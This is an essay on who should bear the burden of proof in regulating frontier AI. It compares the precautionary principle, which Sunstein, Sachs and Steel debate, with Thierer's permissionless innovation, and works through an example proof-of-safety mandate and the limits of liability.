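# The precautionary principle, permissionless innovation and the case against AI safety mandates

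## The precautionary principle, permissionless innovation and proof-of-safety rules for AI

The dispute over AI safety mandates is about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can show whether a frontier AI system is safe. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A proof-of-safety mandate puts the burden on the developer, barring it from developing or releasing a system until it has shown that the system meets a safety standard. Opponents of such mandates would let the developer go ahead until somebody else shows that the system does harm.

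In a risk report of February 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, like its less capable models, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. That review does not settle whether the model is dangerous, so its legal effect would depend on which side bears the burden of proof, meaning which side must produce the evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator shared METR's view, a proof-of-safety mandate would keep the model off the market, but the review would have no effect under a law that put the burden on objectors.

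Both sides draw on older arguments about technology in general. A proof-of-safety mandate applies the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law about how to act on risks that science cannot yet settle. The weak version holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to refuse cost-effective protection. The strong version holds that the state must restrict an activity that may pose a serious risk, even on speculative evidence, unless its proponent shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) but argues that the strong version forbids every option, including precaution.

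The rival idea is permissionless innovation, the default policy of letting people try new technologies without prior approval and dealing with harms as they appear. Its defenders include the policy analyst Adam Thierer. The policy allows exceptions, but whoever wants one has to argue for it.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

Ex ante regulation applies before anyone uses a product, through approvals, licences or compulsory tests. Ex post regulation consists of remedies that apply after harm, such as liability in court and product recalls. Permissionless innovation relies mainly on ex post remedies, while a proof-of-safety mandate is among the strictest ex ante rules. Many ex ante rules are much milder, such as a duty to notify the government of a new product, which doesn't require the maker to prove anything.

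Either default will produce mistakes. A false alarm means restricting something that turns out safe, and a missed harm means allowing something that turns out dangerous. Shifting the burden of proof onto developers leads to more false alarms and fewer missed harms. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability *p*, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss *L*, and holding back a safe one forgoes a benefit *B*. On average, release does better only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, holding back does better only if *L* is more than about a thousand times *B*.

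That calculation needs a value for *p*. In the strict sense, a risk is a case where someone can supply that value. Sunstein's example is a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which comes to one expected death, and he thinks eliminating that risk is worth a lot of money. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. They then cannot evaluate the inequality, and the decision may depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

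### The wording, from Germany to Brussels

The precautionary principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly a principle of foresight. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) follow their contributor Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen in tracing it to a German socio-legal tradition of the 1930s centred on good household management. According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, the principle entered legislation in the clean-air rules of the 1960s and 1970s. The federal government adopted it as a guiding principle of environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

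The German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle* explains what the principle adds to older law. Under that law, the state must prevent damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability, and damage that has already happened can only be repaired. The precautionary principle also has the state act on incomplete knowledge, before a danger arises. To act, the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk. Once it presents them, the burden of proof can shift to the party responsible for the activity, such as the producer, which then has to refute them. The state's response must be proportionate.

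O'Riordan and Cameron list six concepts within the precautionary principle, one of which places the onus of proof on those who propose change. They warn that formal duties of care, together with strict liability for any damage, however unforeseen, "could throttle invention, imagination and growth", but they also think that the same duties, used creatively, might encourage new technology.

The earliest of the international texts, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), already contains a strong version of the principle. Under paragraph 11, the proponents of an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Read literally, this would stop many new activities, since people rarely understand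 the effects of anything new in full.

Ten years later, governments agreed on something much milder. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Damage is irreversible if nobody can undo it later at an acceptable cost. This is the standard form of the weak precautionary principle, which neither obliges a state to ban anything nor shifts the burden of proof. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

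The wording became stricter again in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, helped to convene 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The group's statement, which the organisers published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises "threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It drops the Rio Declaration's limits to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. A second sentence moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes an activity.

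The participants objected to ex post regulation. They argued that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving what had caused the damage. They described a real weakness, but their statement doesn't specify how much proof a proponent must offer. Sunstein notes in passing that everything depends on the amount of proof required. A duty to show that harm is unlikely is weaker than a duty to show that it cannot happen, and some formulations do go as far as the second. He quotes a declaration from a European conference on the seas under which even a small amount of doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

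The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was an attempt to turn the principle into administrative practice. Officials must begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to revision as the science develops. The Commission warned against aiming for zero risk, but it allowed for bans, saying that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

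Of all these texts, the European Commission's passage on the burden of proof is the closest to the AI dispute. European law requires approval before anyone sells drugs, pesticides or food additives, and treats these substances as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission wrote that as long as nobody can evaluate the health risk with sufficient certainty, the legislator has no legal right to authorise the substance, except for tests. But it refused to make this a general principle and wanted officials to consider it case by case. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other products, consumers and the associations that represent them still have to demonstrate the danger.

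The precautionary principle still has no universally accepted definition, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reports that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof as such. Advocates of a proof-of-safety mandate for frontier AI therefore cannot derive it from the principle alone. They also need to argue that frontier AI belongs with drugs and pesticides rather than with ordinary products.

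### Stewart's four versions

The labels "weak" and "strong" are too coarse for comparing actual rules. The legal scholar Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, distinguishes four versions:

1. Nonpreclusion. A lack of scientific certainty about an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm should not preclude regulation.
2. Margin of safety. Regulators should keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
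3. Best available technology. If an activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm, regulators should require the best available technology, unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.
4. Prohibitory. Regulators should prohibit such an activity outright, unless its supporters can make that same showing.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a nonpreclusion rule. The World Charter for Nature mixes versions of the precautionary principle, because the paragraph that says poorly understood activities should not proceed also calls for the best available technologies.

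A proof-of-safety mandate most resembles the prohibitory version because both make an activity unlawful unless its proponent shows that it is safe enough. But the prohibitory version's standard of "no appreciable risk" is vague, whereas a mandate can set a numerical risk limit, and a high limit would make it considerably less strict than the prohibitory version sounds. A mandate can also cover a whole class of products, as drug approval does, so the regulator does not have to establish even an uncertain potential for harm for each product.

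Stewart rejects the strong versions of the precautionary principle as conceptually unsound and expects them to reduce social welfare. He does not think uncertainty alone justifies precaution, but he wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of obtaining more information before they allow a risky activity to proceed. Regulators could therefore delay a dangerous technology on ordinary cost-benefit grounds without reversing the burden of proof.

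Sunstein observes that a precautionary principle can be written for every regulatory tool, including intermediate ones. It could require only the disclosure of possible risks, for instance, or use economic incentives to reduce them. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls.

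### An example mandate

Arguments about proof-of-safety mandates are easier to judge against a specific rule, such as a ban on releasing a frontier model until its developer shows that the chance of it causing a catastrophe is below a stated limit.

The model for this rule is *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper proposing that regulators choose categories of risk and set an acceptable limit for each, and that developers must show they stay below it. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, the same for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers would support their case with tests of a model's behaviour, study of its internal workings, evidence from its training, and operational evidence on, for example, information security and emergency response. The precedent is nuclear power, where a reactor's designers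 must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A working AI law would likewise have to specify the period its limit covers, because a 1 in 100,000 chance per year is a different standard from the same chance over a model's life.

The example applies only at release. *Affirmative safety* would also cover development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual way to regulate training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and might eventually need advance approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

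Choosing the limit is a separate problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes a growing focus on showing that frontier systems are safe enough to deploy, and that some frameworks already require companies to explain why they are going ahead. This is a much weaker requirement than having to persuade a regulator that a number is right. The paper also lists applying criteria for acceptable risk consistently across developers as an unsolved problem.

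Critics call a rule like the example a ban in disguise. They argue that nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose system stays below such a small limit, so a developer would fail no matter how safe its model was. A legislature could then halt the release of frontier models without voting to prohibit it.

The complaint predates frontier AI. Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle*, called "proof of safety" for new food ingredients an impossible demand. Hathcock was an executive at a supplement industry trade group and had an obvious interest in the matter, but it is still true that no finite set of tests can exclude every possible harm. The example mandate requires less, since it tolerates a stated chance of catastrophe. Whether it would amount to a ban depends on how high the limit is and what evidence the regulator would accept. If the probability of catastrophe is subject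 to Knightian uncertainty, meaning no one can honestly put a number on it, developers could not show that they meet even a fairly generous limit.

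## Sunstein's argument that a strong precautionary principle forbids every choice

The most common complaint about the strong precautionary principle is that it costs too much, since a government that took expensive steps against every conceivable risk would soon run out of money. Sunstein calls this the simplest criticism and thinks some version of it is right, but he also thinks it is incomplete. If poverty is dangerous, a principle that requires precautions against danger should also require precautions against becoming poor, so the expensive precautions would violate the principle they were meant to satisfy.

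*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* develops this thought into a general argument. Sunstein argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", and he distinguishes this charge from that of Frank Cross, another legal scholar, who had argued that its effects are perverse. Showing that the principle has perverse effects requires showing that it does more harm than good, while showing that it gives no direction only requires finding some risk, however small, in every option.

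### The argument step by step

Sunstein criticises only the strong version of the principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. To avoid absurdity, he adds that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, so one person's alarm is not enough. Any risk that meets this low threshold creates a presumption in favour of strict controls.

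His argument then runs as follows:

1. The strong principle tells the state to prevent any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. It covers every source of such risks, including regulation itself and a decision to do nothing.
3. In the cases where people invoke the principle, every available option creates at least one plausible risk of this kind.
4. The principle therefore forbids every available option.
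5. A principle that forbids every option cannot help anyone choose between them.

The second step, which Sunstein's argument needs but he does not state separately, is that the principle applies to regulation as well as to private activities. The Wingspread statement uses the words "activity" and "proponent", which seem to describe a company with a product more than a government with a regulation. If the principle covered only private activities, a regulator could follow it without contradiction. Sunstein answers that the principle would then help only people who ignore part of what is at stake. He thinks many people do this without noticing, for psychological reasons such as disliking losses more than they value equal gains.

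Most of his examples support the third step. Regulation can deprive people of something that would have saved lives, as when strict testing delays a useful drug. It can also create substitute risks, which are hazards that appear or grow because of the regulation. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a federal court pointed out that many likely replacements were known to cause cancer. Ground-level ozone appears to harm health even at low levels, but some evidence suggests it also reduces skin cancer and cataracts. A principle that demands protection before anyone has proved cause and effect would therefore require both strict limits on ozone and no limits at all.

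Even a regulation with no such side effects costs money. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a rule that raises prices or reduces employment may shorten some lives. Sunstein cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost and another of a death for every $15 million. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), a shorter version of the argument, also mentions an estimate of $50 million. One study found that a regulation affects mortality twice as much if it reduces the wealth of the poorest fifth of the population rather than the richest fifth.

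These figures are disputed, and Sunstein does not endorse any of them. He cites two economists who consider such deaths possible but unlikely. That possibility is enough for his argument, because the strong principle applies even when harm is unproven.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's best worked example is a dispute over arsenic in drinking water in the first year of George W. Bush's presidency. The American standard allowed 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to lower it to 10. The lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about 5 to 112 a year.

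A regulator who looked only at arsenic would find the choice easy. Keeping the old standard might kill 112 people a year, so precaution favours the new one. But the $200 million may also cost lives, and Sunstein puts the worst case at perhaps 30 a year. Combining his figures gives the following results:

| Regulatory cost per death | Deaths caused by spending $200 million | Net result if the limit saves 5 lives | Net result if the limit saves 112 lives |
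|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 million | about 28 | 23 more deaths | 84 fewer deaths |
| $15 million | about 13 | 8 more deaths | 99 fewer deaths |
| $50 million | 4 | 1 fewer death | 108 fewer deaths |

The table leaves out a substitute risk. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said that in parts of the West and Midwest the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, and the well water was even worse.

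The strong principle requires the state to prevent possible deaths from arsenic, from spending and from wells. The state cannot prevent them all. A compromise of, say, 20 parts per billion does not help, because it would leave some arsenic in the water and still cost money.

A regulator could still choose between the limits by estimating how likely each figure in the table is and picking the limit with the better expected result. That might well be the stricter limit, since it saves lives in four of the six combinations. But the regulator would then be weighing costs against benefits, and the strong principle would contribute nothing to the decision.

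### The argument applied to the example mandate

Releasing a frontier model might plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the strong principle seems to support the example mandate. But blocking a model could also do harm in several ways:

- Researchers might have used the model to find a treatment, or doctors to catch a disease earlier. Some patients would die during the delay.
- People who defend hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks might lose a tool for finding flaws in software, while attackers went on using models that the law did not reach.
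- Outside researchers could not study the model's faults. The developer still could, because the mandate applies only at release, but fewer people would be looking.
- Customers might turn to a less safe model from another country, much as the water companies' customers turned to wells.

If compliance and delay also cost the economy $3 billion a year, the estimate of one death per $15 million implies that this expense causes 200 deaths a year.

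Sunstein's argument requires only that blocking a model could plausibly cause harm, and the harms on the list are plausible. Some might even be catastrophic, for instance if the blocked model would have helped to contain a pandemic. Others may be negligible, and the $3 billion figure is invented, so the list does not show that blocking a model would do more harm than releasing it. Even so, if Sunstein reads the strong principle correctly, it forbids both the release and the mandate. Critics of the mandate cannot use the principle either, because it also forbids having no mandate.

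### Sachs's defence of a rebuttable presumption

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) replies that hardly anyone means what Sunstein takes the principle to mean. Under Sachs's definition, regulation should presumptively apply when an activity or product poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists cannot yet establish the nature or extent of those threats. The proponent can then overcome the presumption by proving that the risk is acceptable. The principle leaves the standard of proof to legislators, but Sachs rejects any requirement to prove zero risk.

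He accuses Sunstein of attacking a caricature built from two obscure and extreme statements, one from an environmental group's testimony to the US Senate and the other from the European seas conference. Sunstein conceded in a later book that the strongest versions of the principle may reflect "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

Sachs's complaint is partly fair. Sunstein's definition covers any possible risk, not only serious ones, and it leaves out the proponent's chance to rebut the presumption. But Sunstein mentions the burden of proof elsewhere in the article, and his plausibility threshold makes the definition less extreme than Sachs implies.

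But making the presumption rebuttable doesn't remove the paralysis. Suppose a mandate poses a serious threat to patients who need new medicines. On a consistent reading, the government, as the mandate's proponent, would have to prove it acceptably safe before adopting it. The developer would have to prove the same about the model. If the evidence is inconclusive, neither can meet the burden of proof.

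Sachs's better reply is that legislatures routinely choose where to place the presumption. Every American state forbids people to practise medicine until they prove that they are qualified. Licensing limits the supply of doctors, which can lead to deaths. According to official figures that Sachs cites, 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, and those areas needed another 16,643 primary care physicians. Yet legislators were still able to decide, and few people would say that letting anyone perform surgery is equally precautionary.

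A precautionary law can also include exceptions to limit its own side effects. Critics of the principle often point out that a ban on the insecticide DDT could increase deaths from malaria. Sachs answers that the Stockholm Convention, the treaty banning DDT, exempts countries that register their intention to use it against mosquitoes.

These examples show that lawmakers can write workable precautionary rules, but not that they used the strong principle to choose them. Legislators presumably require medical licences because they expect untrained surgeons to do more harm than a shortage of doctors would. That is a comparison of risks, which Sunstein doesn't object to.

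Sachs thinks legislators can make such comparisons only roughly. When they pass a law, they often cannot predict how strictly an agency will apply it or how people will respond. He doubts, for instance, that regulators could have estimated how many households would switch to private wells or how contaminated those wells would be. This is a serious problem for cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein favours. It weakens the paralysis argument less, because that argument requires only a plausible chance that some households would switch.

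Sachs also denies that a speculative side effect deserves the same weight as a documented danger. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from children's toys. Manufacturers might conceivably have replaced them with something worse, but Sachs sees no reason why that possibility should have stopped Congress. If he is right, the principle can guide decisions whenever the evidence is clearly better on one side. But this significantly changes the version Sunstein attacked, in which speculative evidence is enough to trigger the principle.

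Sachs has another argument for shifting the burden of proof, which doesn't depend on the definition of precaution. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to study their own products, because bad results could only hurt them. Thirty-five years later, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals companies had introduced, and the EPA had restricted five. Requiring companies to prove safety before they can sell a chemical gives them a reason to do the research.

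The same incentive could lead AI developers to invent better safety tests, but only if they believe a good enough test would get a model approved. Doctors and drug companies know roughly what they have to show and often succeed. If no AI developer could meet the standard, a proof-of-safety mandate would give developers much less reason to work on better tests.

### Steel's consistency requirement

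Philosophers have tried to repair the principle. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) answer the charges that it is ill-defined, absolutist and unscientific, that it is a value judgement, and that it creates new risks. Only the charges of absolutism and new risks bear on Sunstein's argument.

They illustrate absolutism with a hypothetical food additive that gives a person a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of cancer over a 70-year life. Banning it would be absurd. They suggest that a sensible version of the principle should specify how much evidence triggers precaution, or ignore risks below some minimum probability, known as a *de minimis* threshold.

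Their example of a precaution that creates new risks is a pesticide ban in a developing country, which might lead to crop failure and famine. They blame this on framing the decision too narrowly, because someone who thinks only about crop protection and ignores nutrition may choose badly under any decision rule, including maximising expected benefit. They propose applying the precautionary principle to precautionary measures as well.

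But Sunstein arrives at his contradiction by applying the principle to precautionary measures. Once the regulator considers both pollution and famine, the principle seems to require the country both to ban the pesticide and not to ban it. A rule that maximises expected benefit would at least produce an answer from the same information.

Daniel Steel makes a similar criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He points out that a *de minimis* threshold fails whenever a precaution's side effects also exceed it. He also rejects the idea that the state's duty to avoid doing harm outweighs its duty to prevent harm, and that this difference can justify regulation. Regulating is an act of the state, so if a regulation kills people, the state has caused harm, and the distinction would count against regulating.

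Steel's own solution begins by treating the principle as a template. Each version specifies a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution to take when the evidence for such a harm meets that standard. He also requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

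A version of the principle that applies only to catastrophes can, for example, support a carbon tax without also opposing it. Steel considers the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe.

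Whether the example mandate passes the same test depends on how much evidence of danger the principle requires. If the state must prevent anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, the mandate fails, because blocking a model could conceivably cause one too. Another version might require experimental evidence of a specific danger, such as tests in which a model gave novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. The mandate passes under that version if there is such evidence about releasing models and none about blocking them. Whether the principle contradicts itself would then depend on the evidence available, which could change from year to year.

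Efficiency might still count against the mandate. If disabling some of the model's functions before release would remove the danger, and the same version of the principle supported that cheaper measure, Steel's account would favour it over a ban.

In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that Steel never says what makes an outcome catastrophic or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This omission makes the principle hard to apply to AI. A safety mandate that delays new medicines might cause a few thousand deaths a year for decades, and the total could match the death toll of a single disaster. If only sudden disasters count as catastrophes, it passes the consistency test because the definition excludes the mandate's main harm.

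The reviewer also thinks that Steel counts harms two or three times, because Steel wants scientists to assess evidence cautiously, governments to choose cautious decision rules and regulators to apply those rules to the already cautious assessments. The example mandate could have the same fault. Its limit may be very low, the regulator may interpret doubtful test results pessimistically, and the developer loses if the evidence remains inconclusive. Each of these may be reasonable alone, but together they could make the mandate much stricter than its stated limit suggests.

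### Clear rules that may still be wrong

The charge of emptiness does not apply to the mandate, which covers one activity and sets one standard. It requires the regulator to refuse permission if the developer's evidence falls short of that standard, but not to prevent every harm that might follow from the refusal. The second step of Sunstein's argument, that the principle covers risks from every source, therefore does not hold for the mandate.

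An arsenic limit of ten parts per billion likewise gives a water company a clear instruction. The paralysis arose only when the strong principle was used to explain why the limit should be 10 rather than 50. Sunstein claims that no society can be highly precautionary about all risks. He accepts that societies can be precautionary about some, and gives the example of beef, where Europe has been stricter about hormones and the United States about mad cow disease.

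Advocates of the mandate cannot justify it by saying that precaution requires it, because withholding a model is also risky. They have to explain why the law should presume against releasing models rather than against withholding them. They might argue that the worst outcome of a release is much larger or harder to reverse, or that only developers can produce the evidence. These are respectable reasons, and Sunstein could accept any of them in principle. He allows that the principle can be amended to weigh risks against each other, though he thinks this makes it much less distinctive. He later made his own exception for catastrophic risks.

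Sunstein's opponents still face the objection he set aside at the start, that a precautionary rule can lead to the wrong choice. One of his own examples supports this objection. Strict European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported foods, were projected to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where about 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64%. Customs officials could easily apply such a rule, but it may have been a bad one, and most of the cost fell on farmers outside the EU.

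Whether the example mandate is a bad rule in this sense depends on the limit it sets and how many deaths each choice would cause. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and that the limit on its probability is 1 in 100,000. Releasing a model exactly at the limit would cause 100 expected deaths. If holding back a safe model would lead to 1,000 deaths, releasing a model saves lives on average as long as its risk is below about 1 in 10,000. The limit is then too strict, because it blocks every model with a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If holding back a safe model would lead to only 10 deaths, release saves lives on average only when the risk is below about 1 in a million, so the limit is too lenient.

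Those figures are invented, and to replace them someone would have to estimate how long approval would delay a typical model, what people would have done with it and what they would use instead. A fair estimate would also include the mandate's side benefits. For example, developers who improved their information security to win approval might also protect their customers' data. Steel complains that people who study the side effects of regulation usually look only for the bad ones. His reviewer answers that this is a fault in how people have used the method, not in the method itself.

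The estimate also depends on how the mandate is designed. A legislature could follow the DDT treaty and exempt some uses, letting hospitals, security teams and outside safety researchers use an unapproved model under supervision. That would recover some of the lost benefits, but each exemption would also bring back some of the risk.

Sachs suggests that a legislature could bring costs into the rule itself by requiring the applicant to prove that an activity's benefits outweigh its potential harms. The applicant would then do the cost-benefit analysis, and would lose if it was unconvincing. Critics could not fairly accuse an AI mandate written this way of ignoring costs. But the developer would have to produce credible estimates of both a model's benefits and its dangers, and its application could fail if either estimate was lacking.

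## Thierer's case for letting innovators act without prior approval

Adam Thierer would assign the cost-benefit analysis of a new activity to whoever wants to restrict the activity, rather than to the applicant, as Sachs would. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) says the main dividing line in technology policy is "the permission question" of whether people must get public officials' approval before they develop and use new technologies. He thinks they usually shouldn't have to. He wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University.

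### The default and the burden of proof

Thierer would let people go ahead with an invention unless someone makes "a compelling case" that it will bring serious harm to society. He opposes preventive restrictions without clear evidence of actual, not hypothetical, harm. In the expanded edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) also calls for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis in each case and proposes that every new technology law expire within two years unless the legislature renews it. A government that wanted the example mandate would therefore have to show that it addressed a serious harm and was worth its cost, then defend it again within two years.

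In the expanded edition, Thierer says the default is not absolute and ranks the possible responses to a risk from least to most restrictive. The least restrictive is to let people adapt through experience and social norms. Education, labelling and self-regulation come next, then licences and other anticipatory rules, and finally bans. Thierer wants policymakers to start with the least restrictive response. A proof-of-safety mandate is a kind of licence, so he would consider it only after milder measures had failed.

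Thierer objects to licences partly because waiting for one can ruin even a company that gets it. Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone service, spent 18 months obtaining a favourable ruling from the American telecommunications regulator. Skype went ahead without one, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down.

### Learning by trial and error

Thierer's main argument for permissionless innovation as the default is that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will work or what harm they will do, so people have to find out by trying them. He takes this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or the ability to cope with dangers once they appear.

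Wildavsky called the extreme form of anticipation "trial without error", where nobody may attempt anything until they know it will turn out well. In the passage that Thierer quotes, he says that such a rule would stop all activity. He adds that even making experiments more expensive leads to fewer of them, so existing hazards go on causing harm that a new method might have reduced. This second point matters more for AI, because the example mandate does not demand certainty, but any approval process takes time and money.

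Thierer (2022) adds in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that precautionary rules can also miss harms. A regulator tests a product for the problems people have thought of, but some problems show up only in use. Under a mandate, a regulator could therefore delay a safe model and still approve a dangerous one.

In the same essay, Thierer adopts the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", under which policymakers should protect the freedom to innovate while planning intelligently for side effects. Thierer treats it as another name for permissionless innovation. As More words it, the principle requires somewhat more foresight than the slogan "innovation allowed" does, though Thierer also wants developers to build safety into their products voluntarily.

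Among other examples of useful failure, Thierer cites Thomas Edison, who said of his 10,000 failed light bulbs that he had proved those 10,000 ways would not work. But Edison's failures were cheap and immediately obvious, and they harmed nobody outside his laboratory. Trial and error is less reliable when those conditions don't hold. When an illness takes decades to develop, as the cancers caused by asbestos do, many people may be exposed before anyone notices the mistake. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that the public has downloaded. A large enough disaster may also leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

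Thierer quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who describes mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". That is true of most mistakes, but his opponents worry about irreversible ones.

Developers can keep many errors small by testing in a laboratory or releasing a model to a few users first, and the example mandate would still allow laboratory tests. Thierer answers that laboratories do not reveal everything, and he cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that people must evaluate technologies in action. If so, the public takes part in the experiment. That is easier to accept for a spam filter than for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

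### Making firms pay afterwards

Permissionless innovation needs some way of correcting the harms it allows. Thierer relies first on existing law:

- Product liability. A firm may sell a risky product without permission but must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, for example for a defective design or a failure to warn.
- Contract and class actions. Customers can hold companies to their promises, and can sue as a group.
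- Consumer protection. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices.
- Recalls. Many agencies can order a dangerous product off the market.

Thierer would add voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, which is designed for responding to new risks as they emerge instead of listing them all beforehand.

These remedies suit a government that cannot predict much, because a court can look at what a product did instead of forecasting what it will do. The prospect of paying damages also gives the firm, which knows its product best, a reason to make it safer. For ordinary failures, such as a leak of personal data or a crash involving a self-driving car, these remedies may well work better than prior approval.

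Liability works badly for catastrophes because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. For example, a model might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value that American agencies use, the damage would be $100 trillion and the expected damage $1 billion. A developer with assets of $500 billion could lose only those assets, so its expected liability would be $5 million. A safety measure that cost $100 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million but the developer's expected liability by only $2.5 million, so a developer that cared only about liability would not pay for it.

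Economists call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. Smaller developers have even less to lose. Managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but then the public is relying on their judgement rather than on the law.

The other remedies have similar limits. The Federal Trade Commission's policy on unfairness excludes merely speculative harms, so the agency could not easily use its unfairness power against a disaster that had not yet happened. Thierer is also wary of too much liability. He praises Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell warn in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017) that overly strict liability can dull innovation too. But the more a legislature shields developers from lawsuits, the weaker the argument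 that lawsuits make prior approval unnecessary.

### A principle with a bad direction

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, equates the precautionary principle with a preference for the status quo and calls it "a recipe for technological and economic stasis". He disagrees with Sunstein, who argued that the strong version of the principle leads in no direction.

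Sunstein's and Thierer's criticisms are compatible because they concern different uses of the principle. Sunstein applies it to every risk, including the risks of regulation, so it forbids regulation as well as innovation. Thierer describes regulators who apply it only to new products. They notice the harm a product might do but overlook what people lose without it, so they tend to refuse approval, which favours the status quo.

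Thierer quotes Frank Cross as saying that there is no "risk-free lunch". Like Cross, he has to show that refusing innovators permission has generally done more harm than it has prevented. His main evidence is the growth of the internet after American policymakers opened it to commerce in the 1990s and chose to regulate it lightly.

His criticism also depends on a very demanding definition of precaution. In both editions of his book, he defines the precautionary principle as restricting innovations until developers can prove that the innovations will not harm individuals, groups, "cultural norms" or existing traditions, among other things. The Rio Declaration and even the Wingspread statement are much narrower, since they concern the environment or human health. The example mandate does not fit his definition either, because it covers only catastrophes and tolerates a small chance of one.

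Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University think that this kind of description has affected policy. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they object that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as tantamount to luddism in order to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. Even if they are right about the motives, that doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Their objection that precaution is being caricatured is stronger. A table in the 2016 edition matches the precautionary principle with "fear of risk and uncertainty" and permissionless innovation with embracing them. This leaves out people who welcome most new technology but want to require approval for a few dangerous kinds.

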